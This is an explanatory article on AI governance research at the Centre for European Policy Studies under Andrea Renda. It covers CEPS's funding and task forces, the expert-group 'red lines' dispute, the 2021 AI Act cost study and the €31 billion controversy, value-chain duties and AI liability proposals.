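# AI governance research at the Centre for European Policy Studies under Andrea Renda

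## CEPS, the GRID unit and its first work on AI, to 2020

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels, founded in 1983. It is a Belgian non-profit association and covers most areas of European Union policy, from finance and migration to energy and digital technology. In 2025 it had 81 staff and about 160 member organisations, worked on 126 projects and issued around 200 publications, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

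Most of CEPS's work on artificial intelligence comes from one unit, Global Governance, Regulation, Innovation and the Digital Economy (GRID). On the unit's web page, CEPS lists about thirty people, from research assistants to senior advisers and outside associates. Besides AI, the unit has projects on cybersecurity, quantum computing, EU research funding and digital skills, and since 2025 it has done much more work on health.

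Andrea Renda leads the unit and has been CEPS's Director of Research since 1 November 2023. His staff page, CEPS's *Andrea Renda*, also lists a professorship in digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence and advisory posts with the European Commission, the European Parliament and the OECD. He has a doctorate in law and economics, and before AI he mainly studied how governments estimate the costs and benefits of their rules. According to L&E LAB's *Prof. Andrea Renda*, a profile at a Rome university where he once taught, he led several such studies for the Commission. The unit drew on that experience for its 2021 study of what the AI Act would cost.

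Much of GRID's output concerns EU laws that have not yet been adopted. In most fields only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Before an important proposal, its officials write an impact assessment, which compares the likely costs and benefits of the options. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then each amend the text. Negotiators from all three institutions usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, after which Parliament and Council must both approve the result. Unlike a directive, a regulation then binds companies without needing national laws to implement it.

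The AI Act is a regulation of this kind. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements, before they go on sale. Their makers must also run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that keep the product compliant. Chatbots and generated images carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face almost no new obligations. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable models.

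### Studies, task forces and opinions

GRID publishes its work on AI as commissioned studies, task force reports and signed opinions. A client, often an EU institution, sets the question for a commissioned study and pays for it. A task force is a series of closed meetings of companies, officials, academics and civil society groups, most of whom pay to attend, and CEPS researchers write a report at the end. Individual researchers sign the opinions. CEPS published 72 short commentaries across all its fields in 2025.

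None of these gives the view of CEPS as an institution. In its integrity statement, *Independence of research*, CEPS disclaims any institutional position and adds that its researchers often disagree with one another. The phrase "CEPS recommends" therefore always refers to what particular people wrote.

The task force is the least familiar of the three forms and draws the most suspicion. CEPS described the procedure in the prospectus for its 2026 task force on the Commission's Apply AI Strategy. CEPS researchers first send members a background note with the main questions. Members can submit a presentation or other material at least a week before the meeting. The meeting lasts up to four hours and opens with invited speakers and members' presentations, followed by debate. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. After three meetings in each of three tracks (health,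 cars and transport, government), the rapporteurs, who are the researchers running the project, draft the report. Members comment on the drafts and can propose passages, which the rapporteurs may edit or reject. The published report names all members and observers, but only the rapporteurs are responsible for its content, and no member has to endorse it.

The price of a seat, before 21% VAT, depends on who wants it:

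| Participant | One track | Two tracks | Three tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or association outside CEPS | €4,000 | €7,000 | €10,000 |
| Corporate or association member of CEPS | €2,200 | €4,000 | €5,500 |
| Premium corporate member of CEPS | free | free | free |
| Civil society group outside CEPS | €400 | €750 | €1,100 |
| Academic | free | free | free |

"Free" means something different in the two rows where it appears. Premium corporate members already pay CEPS €30,000 a year.

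### Money and independence

The obvious worry is that companies are buying influence over research that officials will treat as neutral, and CEPS's own marketing gives some grounds for it. In the prospectus, CEPS tells members that they will "steer the research agenda" of the meetings, see drafts before their competitors do, and receive credit under the heading of "co-authorship" of the plans for each sector. It also offers sponsorship to organisations that want a leading role in shaping the agenda. But on the task force's web page, CEPS promises that members' contributions "do not determine its conclusions", and in the integrity statement it says members have no power to determine research results, recommendations or the agenda of meetings.

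These texts are compatible on conclusions, since the rapporteurs do the drafting, but they are hard to reconcile on agendas. "Steer" may only mean "suggest topics", but a company reading the prospectus would reasonably expect more than that. It doesn't help that Renda, the Director of Research, both coordinates the task force and is the contact for sponsors.

In its accounts for 2025, CEPS attributes 13.5% of its net income to membership fees, 11.7% to projects for private organisations and 6.9% to events. Its corporate members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. No member may supply more than 2.5% of annual income. Julian Blum, an analyst at a French government planning office, puts CEPS's budget at €6.2 million a year in *Think tanks in Brussels* (2026), which would make the cap about €155,000. If all six technology companies paid the top membership fee,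 they would together contribute €180,000, or roughly 3% of the budget. This small share excludes sponsorship and project work. A cap on each member also does little to limit the combined influence of several firms that want the same thing from a law.

EU institutions provide much more, with grants and contracts that add up to 45.8% of income in the published breakdown (the accompanying text gives "just over 40%"). The Commission, whose proposals GRID evaluates, is CEPS's largest funder and alone provides 35.8%. CEPS responds that it wins most of this work in open tenders and that no contract may fix the findings in advance. Blum ranks it third among some twenty Brussels think tanks for diversity of funding, with 42 funders of four types. He sees no strict causal link between money and findings, but he expects a framing effect because some subjects attract grants more easily than others.

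Outside criticism of CEPS goes back at least a decade. *Thinking allowed?* (2016), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, found that CEPS had had at least 20 listed meetings with senior Commission officials since December 2014, more than any other think tank, while declaring under €10,000 in lobbying costs. CEPS replied that the meetings were interviews and debates about its research, that it promoted no specific interest, and that it would have declared zero costs if the form had offered that option. The campaigners still considered CEPS's work indirect lobbying because it gives companies a platform and access. Their examples, from energy and trade, document access well but do not show that a company changed a finding.

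From 2017 to 2020, Renda held the Google Chair for Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, a postgraduate school in Bruges. In those years he also ran CEPS's first task force on AI, whose members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and sat on the Commission's expert group on AI. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) drew attention to this overlap. Renda answered that he had applied for the chair and been selected without Google's involvement, that Google never interfered, and that he had served on the expert group as an independent member. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who studies technology companies' funding of academics, told the outlet that money need not change anyone's mind, because scholars critical of the companies apply less often for posts the companies pay for. This could happen even if Renda's account is entirely true.

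### The 2019 report

The first AI task force met four times in 2018. Joining cost €1,500 for CEPS's corporate members, €5,000 for other companies and €300 for academics and civil society groups, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, CEPS's page for the second meeting. The task force's report appeared in February 2019, with 44 recommendations and Renda as the only author. It is not entirely clear whose views the report contains. According to the imprint, Renda wrote in a personal capacity, but the text repeatedly attributes proposals to "the CEPS Task Force".

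The timing of *Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2019) explains much of its content. The Commission's expert group, which included Renda, had published draft ethics guidelines for AI in December 2018, and the final version was due within months. Renda's main complaint was that the draft was one more list of principles. It did not separate what EU law already required from what was merely good practice. He argued that enforcing the principles as written would lead to massive over-regulation, and that without enforcement they would be wishful thinking.

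He proposed sorting the principles into three levels:

- **Lawful AI** covers duties that follow from the EU's basic values and bind everyone, such as avoiding harm, respecting privacy and not discriminating.
- **Responsible AI** covers good development practice, such as transparency, monitoring and designing systems to complement people.
- **Sustainable AI** covers systems that actively serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, for instance through low carbon emissions or better education. The EU might demand this level only in some cases, such as AI that public bodies buy.

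Renda also wanted the guidelines to name prohibited uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons and leaving certain life-or-death decisions entirely to an algorithm. Predictive policing, social credit scoring and untargeted facial recognition would count as borderline and go to supervised trials. The guidelines would also include practical advice for developers on reducing risk and for users on seeking redress, all in an online document open to revision.

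Renda looked for places where existing laws might become obsolete, rather than calling for radical legal change. He was bolder on industrial policy, proposing a shared European research centre (a "CERN for AI") and a publicly steered programme, "Mission IT", to connect research, education and investment. He thought the one major element missing from the Commission's plans was a link to the Sustainable Development Goals, which he saw as Europe's best chance to distinguish itself.

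This looks partly like a report that technology companies paid for. The warnings about over-regulation would have pleased them, as would Renda's objection to requiring that every AI system be designed for all users. The call for prohibitions is less obviously what they wanted, given what was happening in the expert group at the same time.

### The High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on ethics, policy and investment. According to the Commission, the group produced two main documents in its first year. Neither was binding. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, of April 2019, set seven requirements: human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The second document, of June 2019, made 33 recommendations on policy and investment.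 Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that the members argued for risk-based governance in these recommendations.

The dispute is about what the members took out of the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had the task of drawing up "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow. Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the candidates included autonomous weapons research, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition and AI that conceals what it is. By his account, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The guidelines kept the uses only as "critical concerns". Metzinger later told EUobserver that these members had threatened to walk out and that the chair, a former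 Nokia executive, had instructed him to drop the word "non-negotiable". In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) had already called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

Other members support parts of this account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said industry colleagues played down risks, and a trade union representative said the Commission chose the group undemocratically. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobby associations. EUobserver also counted 26, but out of 56 members, six of whom came from civil society. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a group member who headed the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, praised the group as "very diverse" in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She did not comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her about the red lines. The account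 of the red lines is fairly solid, since several insiders are on record and the people they name have not denied it.

Academics also pressed for a cut. A passage on long-term risks, including systems that might escape human control, was reduced to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject.

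Renda's position was between Metzinger's and that of the side that wanted no prohibited uses. Two months before the final guidelines came out, he had argued in print for prohibiting some uses, but his list was shorter than Metzinger's. Metzinger wanted to rule out citizen scoring and face recognition, which Renda considered borderline cases to test. The final guidelines included neither Renda's prohibitions nor his ranking of principles. The AI Act later banned social scoring and some uses of face recognition, which is closer to Metzinger's list.

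The Commission took only some of the advice it received. After it published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that it had not listened to its own experts. EUobserver found only five of the seven requirements in the proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021. The Commission explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being, the requirement closest to Renda's "sustainable AI", was too vague for a legal act.

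## The 2021 study of what the AI Act would cost

The White Paper of February 2020 proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI, and the Commission then needed an estimate of their cost to companies. It hired CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, with Renda as project leader. According to CEPS's project page, the job came under a standing contract for impact assessment work with DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the risks of AI and other countries' rules, analysed the public consultation on the White Paper, and estimated the costs.

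They found strong evidence in the literature that AI can affect every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for better or worse. Discrimination was the best documented harm. They concluded that the risk depends mainly on how people use and govern a system, which fits a law that classifies AI systems by use. None of the seven countries they compared had tried a comprehensive law covering all sectors. Canada already graded automated government decisions by impact, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed a five-level scale with a full or partial ban at the top.

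For the consultation, the team read 408 position papers and 6,667 free-text answers. At least 74 papers called the definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement. At least 23% of the papers broadly supported the planned requirements and at least 12% opposed them, while more than half did not mention them. Costs later dominated the argument, but 344 of the 408 papers did not explicitly mention them.

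### Where the 17% comes from

The team used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating the cost of regulation. The analyst lists the tasks that a rule creates, estimates the hours for each and multiplies them by an hourly wage. The team adopted the German government's version, which has standard times for tasks such as checking data or holding a meeting. The AI Act had no published text yet, so they estimated the cost of the five requirements in the White Paper.

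The researchers estimated compliance costs for one "AI unit", a system that costs €170,000 to develop. A system costing €340,000 counts as two units. They based the €170,000 figure on commercial websites that put a custom system at $100,000 to $300,000. This is thin evidence, but they argued that the exact price hardly matters, because they asked experts to judge compliance costs as a share of it. They assumed a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

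| Requirement | Staff hours | Cost of those hours | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Records and documents | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

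The other costs are mostly for extra staff. Record-keeping, for example, takes 5% of a data officer's year, and robustness takes 5% of a data scientist's year plus €5,000 of outside security testing.

The widely quoted claim that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from dividing €29,277 by €170,000, which gives 17.2%. The 17% figure applies to a company that builds a high-risk system and doesn't already do any of the required work. Few companies are in that position, since most at least test whether their product works.

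To allow for this, Renda and colleagues assumed that data-intensive sectors were better prepared. They capped the saving at 50%, gave the IT sector the full amount and assumed the other sectors would catch up gradually. By 2025 the average cost would be about 36% lower, at €18,629 per unit, or 11%. This second figure is much less certain than the first, because nobody had measured the cap or how fast the other sectors would catch up.

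Some choices kept the estimate low. Most experts at a workshop in October 2020 said €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the cost to about 31% of €170,000, although paying developers more would also make the system itself more expensive. The team also excluded outside legal advice, although companies expected to need it and the rates found ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour.

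### A small firm with one system

Besides meeting the requirements, a company must pay to show that it has met them. The team borrowed two procedures for this from the EU's rules on medical devices. In one, the type examination, a notified body (an independent certifier) tests a single product. The team estimated that this costs €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already goes through a similar check under another law. It took the number of hours needed for the paperwork from an earlier study of laptops.

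The other procedure relies on a quality management system. The figures came largely from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. Of the 11 workshop participants who answered a survey, six considered his figures the most realistic. A company setting up such a system from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,050 once and €71,400 every year.

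Setting up a quality management system accounts for only €80,000 to €160,000 of the upper figure, though people usually cite the whole amount as the price of one. The rest covers audits, a separate information security system, staff training and paperwork for the product.

For smaller companies the team treated about half of the one-off costs as fixed and scaled the other half by headcount. They charged the yearly costs in full. A company with 50 employees and one high-risk system would then pay roughly:

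| | No quality management system | Existing system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One-off costs | €145,000–248,000 | €88,000–131,000 |
| Yearly costs | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| First year in total | €216,000–319,000 | €159,000–202,000 |

The five requirements come on top, at up to €29,277 for a system of the reference size.

The right-hand column is probably too high, because its yearly costs include €62,400 for one full-time employee to look after the quality management system. The team wrote that a company that already has such a system cannot separate this cost from its normal business, but included it anyway. Without it, the first year would cost about €97,000 to €140,000.

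### From one system to the whole market

The team estimated the total for the EU by dividing the size of the AI market by €170,000 to get a number of units, then multiplying that number by the compliance cost per unit. Two commercial forecasts put the EU market in 2025 at €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion, or about 186,000 and 390,000 units. If the law covered all of them and no company had prepared, the requirements would cost €5.5 billion to €11.4 billion that year. Deducting what companies already do reduces this to €3.5 billion to €7.3 billion. The team then assumed that 10% of AI is high-risk, which leaves €347 million to €726 million.

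The calculation depends most on the 10% figure, which is a guess. The team wrote that the real share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition and on how companies reacted to it.

Certification would add €727 million on the higher forecast, for a total of about €1.5 billion in 2025. This assumes that every high-risk system goes through a type examination. Experts had told the team that notified bodies rarely if ever examine products containing software in this way, and the team doubted that it was feasible. The total leaves out the cost of new quality management systems, which the proposed AI Act required of every provider of a high-risk system, but it includes outside examinations that most providers would not need because the proposal allowed them to check their own systems.

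### What the Commission kept and changed

In its impact assessment, published with the proposal in April 2021, the Commission copied the cost of each requirement to the euro. It also kept the €170,000 system and both market forecasts. Its conclusions were nevertheless much lower:

| | Renda and colleagues | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per high-risk system, less existing practice | €18,629 (11%) | €6,000–7,000 (4–5%) |
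| Share of AI that is high-risk | 10% | 5–15% |
| Requirements, EU total in 2025 | €347–726 million | €100–500 million |
| Certification, EU total in 2025 | €727 million | about €100 million |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,050 | not counted |

Most of the gap comes from two costs that the Commission removed. It took out robustness and accuracy (€10,733) because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight (€7,764) because that cost falls on the user of the system. It then cut the remaining €10,000 or so by a third to account for what companies already do.

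The first deletion goes too far. The €10,733 included tests against deliberate attacks and outside security checks, which a company could easily skip if the law did not require them. Moving human oversight to the user is fair in an estimate of what AI developers pay, but users still have to pay for it. The Commission estimated that cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year and then left it out of the totals.

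The lower certification figure has a better basis, since under the proposal only a minority of high-risk systems needed an outside assessor. For those, the Commission presumed that the supplier already had a quality management system. Renda and colleagues had heard that this was true of most established medical device companies, but they thought small firms were less likely to have one and warned that the upfront cost could keep them out of the market. The Commission's impact assessment did not mention these doubts from its contractors, and concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

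In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson examined the costs for individual companies. They explained and criticised the Commission's analysis, and commented on the objections of a think tank whose much larger estimate was already in the news.

### The €31 billion dispute

The think tank was the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced the think tank's report in July 2021. The announcement also put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. ITIF's summary, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), adds that the estimate excludes deterred investment and the departure of entrepreneurs.

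The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the CEPS study. One projection by Renda and colleagues used the higher market forecast, covered all AI and made no deduction for what companies already do. Its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. Their projection for high-risk systems alone, which deducts existing practice, adds up to €2.4 billion over the same years, or €4.4 billion with certification.

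Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had helped write the study, replied that September in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They objected that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and that the 17% figure applies only to companies that don't already meet any of those requirements. They were right on both points, and the first is enough to invalidate the €31 billion estimate.

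Mueller's fallback argument was that sectors worth about 35% of the economy, including education, health and finance, counted as high-risk. The CEPS authors answered that the proposal listed particular uses within sectors, such as systems that assess students or decide who gets a place in education. Even at 35%, the five-year total would be about €11 billion. In a follow-up that December, *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) instead argued that the legal definition of AI was broad enough to take in much ordinary software. This was a better objection, since a wider definition would enlarge the market that the study had to measure. The CEPS authors defended their 10% by pointing out that the Commission's range of 5% to 15% was also only an estimate, but they accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge their figure.

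The CEPS reply is less convincing on small firms. Mueller had written that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. The authors called this too high and suggested that he had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. But they had made the same addition in their own study, where the first-year cost for a company of 100 people without a quality management system runs from €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller's "up to" was accurate for that company, though misleading as a typical cost because it took the top of the range for a firm with no such system in place.

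People outside CEPS also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting it, while Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system. The cost study supports the staff on established manufacturers and Mueller on start-ups.

### Forty percent of profits

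Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, cited the €400,000 figure when he asked for a new impact assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He gave the example of a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. He wrote that a quality management system was a one-off cost of "at least €400,000" and would therefore cut the company's €1 million profit by 40%.

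But €400,000 was the most that Renda and colleagues expected, and it includes the first year's running costs. For the same company, the one-off costs would take 19% to 33% of one year's profit, and the running costs about 7% of profit every year. If the company already had a quality management system, the one-off costs would take 12% to 17% of one year's profit.

Voss also wrongly called this company an average European SME. The Commission put the average SME's value added, roughly its sales minus what it buys from others, at €174,000 a year. A company that small could hardly afford €71,400 a year for one product, so his worry about small firms was sounder than his arithmetic. His other complaints, about the €32 wage and the missing legal fees, repeated reservations industry had already raised with the study team.

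### Estimates since 2021

Renda and colleagues expected the law to take effect in 2022 and assumed that companies would adapt quickly after that. It entered into force in 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed the high-risk duties. The study also predates the separate duties for general-purpose AI models. The team warned that companies building on models trained by others could struggle to document the training data. But the costs for a custom system worth €170,000 don't indicate what the maker of a very large model would pay. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the general-purpose duties separately, as a share of the total investment in a model.

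Technical standards have also turned out to require more work than the study allowed for. The team budgeted about €100 to buy a standard. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the European standards bodies were planning about 35, and a company could need 6 to 12 months to implement one of them.

The newer cost figures come mainly from industry. In March 2026 a group of industry associations asked for a delay to the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) gives initial costs of up to €319,000 for an SME, plus up to €150,000 a year, and attributes the first figure to the Commission's impact assessment. That figure actually comes from the CEPS study, where it is the top of the range for a company of 50 people with no quality management system, and it already includes €71,400 of yearly costs.

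The associations also cited a second figure, €600,000, from a March 2025 study for the German AI Association. A day later Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, broke this down into €300,000 of annual operating costs, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. She presented the sum as an initial cost, with up to €150,000 a year to follow, although at least half of it recurs every year. She thus repeated Voss's confusion with larger numbers. The higher amounts for staff and certification may still be more realistic than a wage of €32 an hour.

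Bonefeld-Dahl cites DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that the AI Act costs the whole economy €3.3 billion a year. This is more than four times Renda and colleagues' upper estimate of €726 million for the cost of the requirements in 2025, and about a tenth of the €31 billion in her headline. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission expected its package of digital simplification measures to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs. The changes to the AI Act are one part of that package.

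## Advice during the AI Act negotiations and on international rules, 2021 to 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed almost all the duties for a high-risk AI system on its "provider", normally the company that sold the system or put it into service under its own name. Companies that used the system had far fewer duties. But one firm may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into software and a fourth buy the software. The provider may then lack information it needs to comply.

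Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, described seven common ways of dividing this work. Alex Engler was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped to fund the paper. For a high-risk system under the 2021 proposal, the seven arrangements work out roughly as follows:

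| Arrangement | Legal provider | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system for its own use | That company | That company |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | The client | Mostly the contractor |
| A developer sells access to a finished system | The developer | The developer; customers see only what goes in and comes out |
| A vendor sells software that trains a model on the buyer's data | Probably the vendor | The vendor has the code, the buyer has the data |
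| A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from the buyer's data | The vendor, unless the buyer changes the system substantially | The vendor knows the original system, the buyer knows the new data |
| A developer sells a model that a second firm trains further | Either or both, depending on the purpose and the changes | The developer has the original data; the second firm has its own data and can test the model |
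| A company combines several systems into one product | Usually that company | The original developers know the parts, the company knows the combination |

Because contractors did not count as providers, a company could avoid the law by selling its work as a contracting service instead of as software. The client would then be responsible for a system it might not understand.

Software that trains on the buyer's data posed a harder problem. Engler and Renda gave the example of programs that help American colleges set tuition. The vendor writes the code but never sees the colleges' data, and the colleges cannot change the code, so neither can assess the whole system alone.

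The proposal allowed the provider's legal duties to pass to a customer that made a "substantial modification", but the original provider would decide in its own conformity assessment which later changes counted as substantial. This gave vendors some control over when their customers took on those duties.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose a large developer trains a language model and sells access to it online. A small software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

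Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the small firm is the provider. The large developer would probably have had no duties under the 2021 proposal, because the proposal classified systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Engler and Renda concluded that makers of such models would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape oversight.

The small firm must still vouch for the tool's training data, accuracy and robustness. It reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive a reply. The firm cannot look inside the model, and thorough testing is expensive because it pays by the amount of data it sends. If the developer hands over the model itself, the firm can examine it much more closely and train it further on its own examples. The firm still won't have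 the original training data, so it needs good documentation from the developer.

The employer has different information. It knows the jobs, the applicants and how its recruiters use the rankings.

Engler and Renda applied an idea from law and economics to this, the "cheapest cost avoider", which holds that the law should place responsibility on whoever can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. In the recruitment case, however, the developer understands the model, while the other two companies see the risks in use. They therefore wanted developers to share information, and duties to be divided according to who knew the model best and who chose its data.

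### The recommendations and the adopted law

In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might become part of a high-risk one. Engler and Renda thought this would cover practically all general-purpose systems except those of small and medium-sized companies, which the text exempted. They objected that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. They also opposed leaving general-purpose models out of the rules, because developers could then push all the duties onto their customers.

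Their six recommendations compare with the Act adopted in 2024 as follows:

| Engler and Renda, 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk uses; require cooperation or encourage handing over the model | No preference between the two, but suppliers must agree in writing with high-risk providers on information and technical access |
| Use "soft commitments" for model makers, including a voluntary code and statements of suitable uses | Binding duties for model makers, with a code of practice as one way to show compliance |
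| Discourage high-risk software that comes with training code but no data | No specific rule |
| Exempt open-source AI, while regulating its use | Partial exemption, which excludes high-risk systems and the documentation duties of the most capable models |
| Clarify who the provider is in each arrangement | Rules for rebranding, substantial changes and new high-risk purposes |
| Make users inform the people affected and assign trained staff to oversight | Both duties included |

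The Act is closest to the paper on users' duties and furthest from it on general-purpose models. The heading "soft commitments" is slightly misleading, since one option was to require developers to state which uses they had planned for, but the legislators went well beyond this. All makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy, and most must also give technical documentation to firms that build on their models. Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

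This last group of duties rests on a different view of risk from that of Engler and Renda, who thought most of the risk came from how people use a model. They also described general-purpose models as confined to a limited range of tasks. That description soon looked dated, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the paper appeared. The legislators kept the use-based rules but added duties for dangers that might come from a very capable model regardless of how its customers use it.

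The eventual code of practice also differs from the one in the paper, in which Engler and Renda had imagined developers explaining how to use their models in a trustworthy way. Signatories of the actual code must organise risk management inside their own companies. One commitment, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses, requires them to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. Joining the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties behind it whether or not they join. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission would gain powers to demand access to frontier models.

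For the recruitment tool, the large developer must now give the small firm information about the model, including its capabilities and limits. The firm is still the provider and does the conformity assessment, although the Digital Omnibus has delayed that duty until December 2027. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and have trained people oversee it. But the firm may still use the model through an API, the arrangement that worried Engler and Renda most. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Engler continued to argue that developers should transfer their models to the firms that use them.

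There is no documented causal link between the paper and these provisions. The matches are weak evidence of influence because the paper often backed existing amendments. Its proposals on users came from a draft report by two parliamentary committees, and a third committee had already proposed an open-source exemption. Others were also criticising the draft Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had published a critique by the law professor Lilian Edwards, *Expert opinion* (2022), six months before the CEPS paper. The paper credits the institute with suggesting "deployers" as a better word than "users", and the adopted Act uses that word.

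Renda also took part in the debate over how the Act should define AI, writing an explainer called *What's in a name?*, which CEPS lists under *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The definition had already come up in the dispute over costs.

Who counts as the provider is still not fully settled. In June 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE published *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, a project on how to allocate responsibility when companies update or repurpose AI systems. One of its two papers is largely about substantial modification.

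### Who pays for harm

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, but it does not give victims a general right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims under national law easier. According to the news site EUbusiness, the proposal included a "presumption of causality", which would have spared victims from explaining in detail how a company's fault had led to the damage. Victims could also have obtained evidence from companies in cases involving high-risk AI.

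The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the official reason was a lack of agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, defended it as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss also said he would consider dropping it if it added no value.

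CEPS published a commentary that same month, *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), which called for a stronger law than the one the Commission was abandoning. It had four main elements:

- a regulation, so that the same rules apply in every member state;
- an easier burden of proof for victims, especially where the AI is riskier, and liability without fault for prohibited systems;
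- joint liability that reaches back to the developers of the underlying models;
- compensation for harms that existing rules may miss, such as discrimination and damage to reputation.

The commentary's economic argument is that companies already face 27 sets of liability rules, which small firms can least afford to navigate. This is a good reason to harmonise the rules, but a uniform law could lower legal fees and still increase what companies pay in damages. The commentary also cites a 2020 estimate that new liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion in value to the EU economy. That figure includes wider benefits such as fewer accidents, so it does not measure the effect of these four proposals.

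Renda then chaired a CEPS task force on AI liability, with the researcher Artur Bogucki as rapporteur. In *The European approach to liability for the AI Age*, CEPS planned four meetings between June and October 2025 on gaps in current law, standards of liability, proof of causation, and the division of liability between developers and users. The stated aim was more modest than in the commentary: EU-wide minimum standards that would complement national law instead of replacing it. CEPS still describes the final report as planned, and its page for the task force contains no recommendations.

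Joint liability is the most contested of these ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Parliament, also proposes harmonised rules and liability without fault for high-risk systems, but it would hold a single operator responsible so that a victim knows whom to sue. In the recruitment case, a rejected applicant would not have to work out whether the model, the software or the employer was to blame. CEPS's commentary raises a fair concern that a dominant developer could make its customers sign away their right to recover the money from it. A law could give the victim one defendant and protect that defendant's right to claim against the developer.

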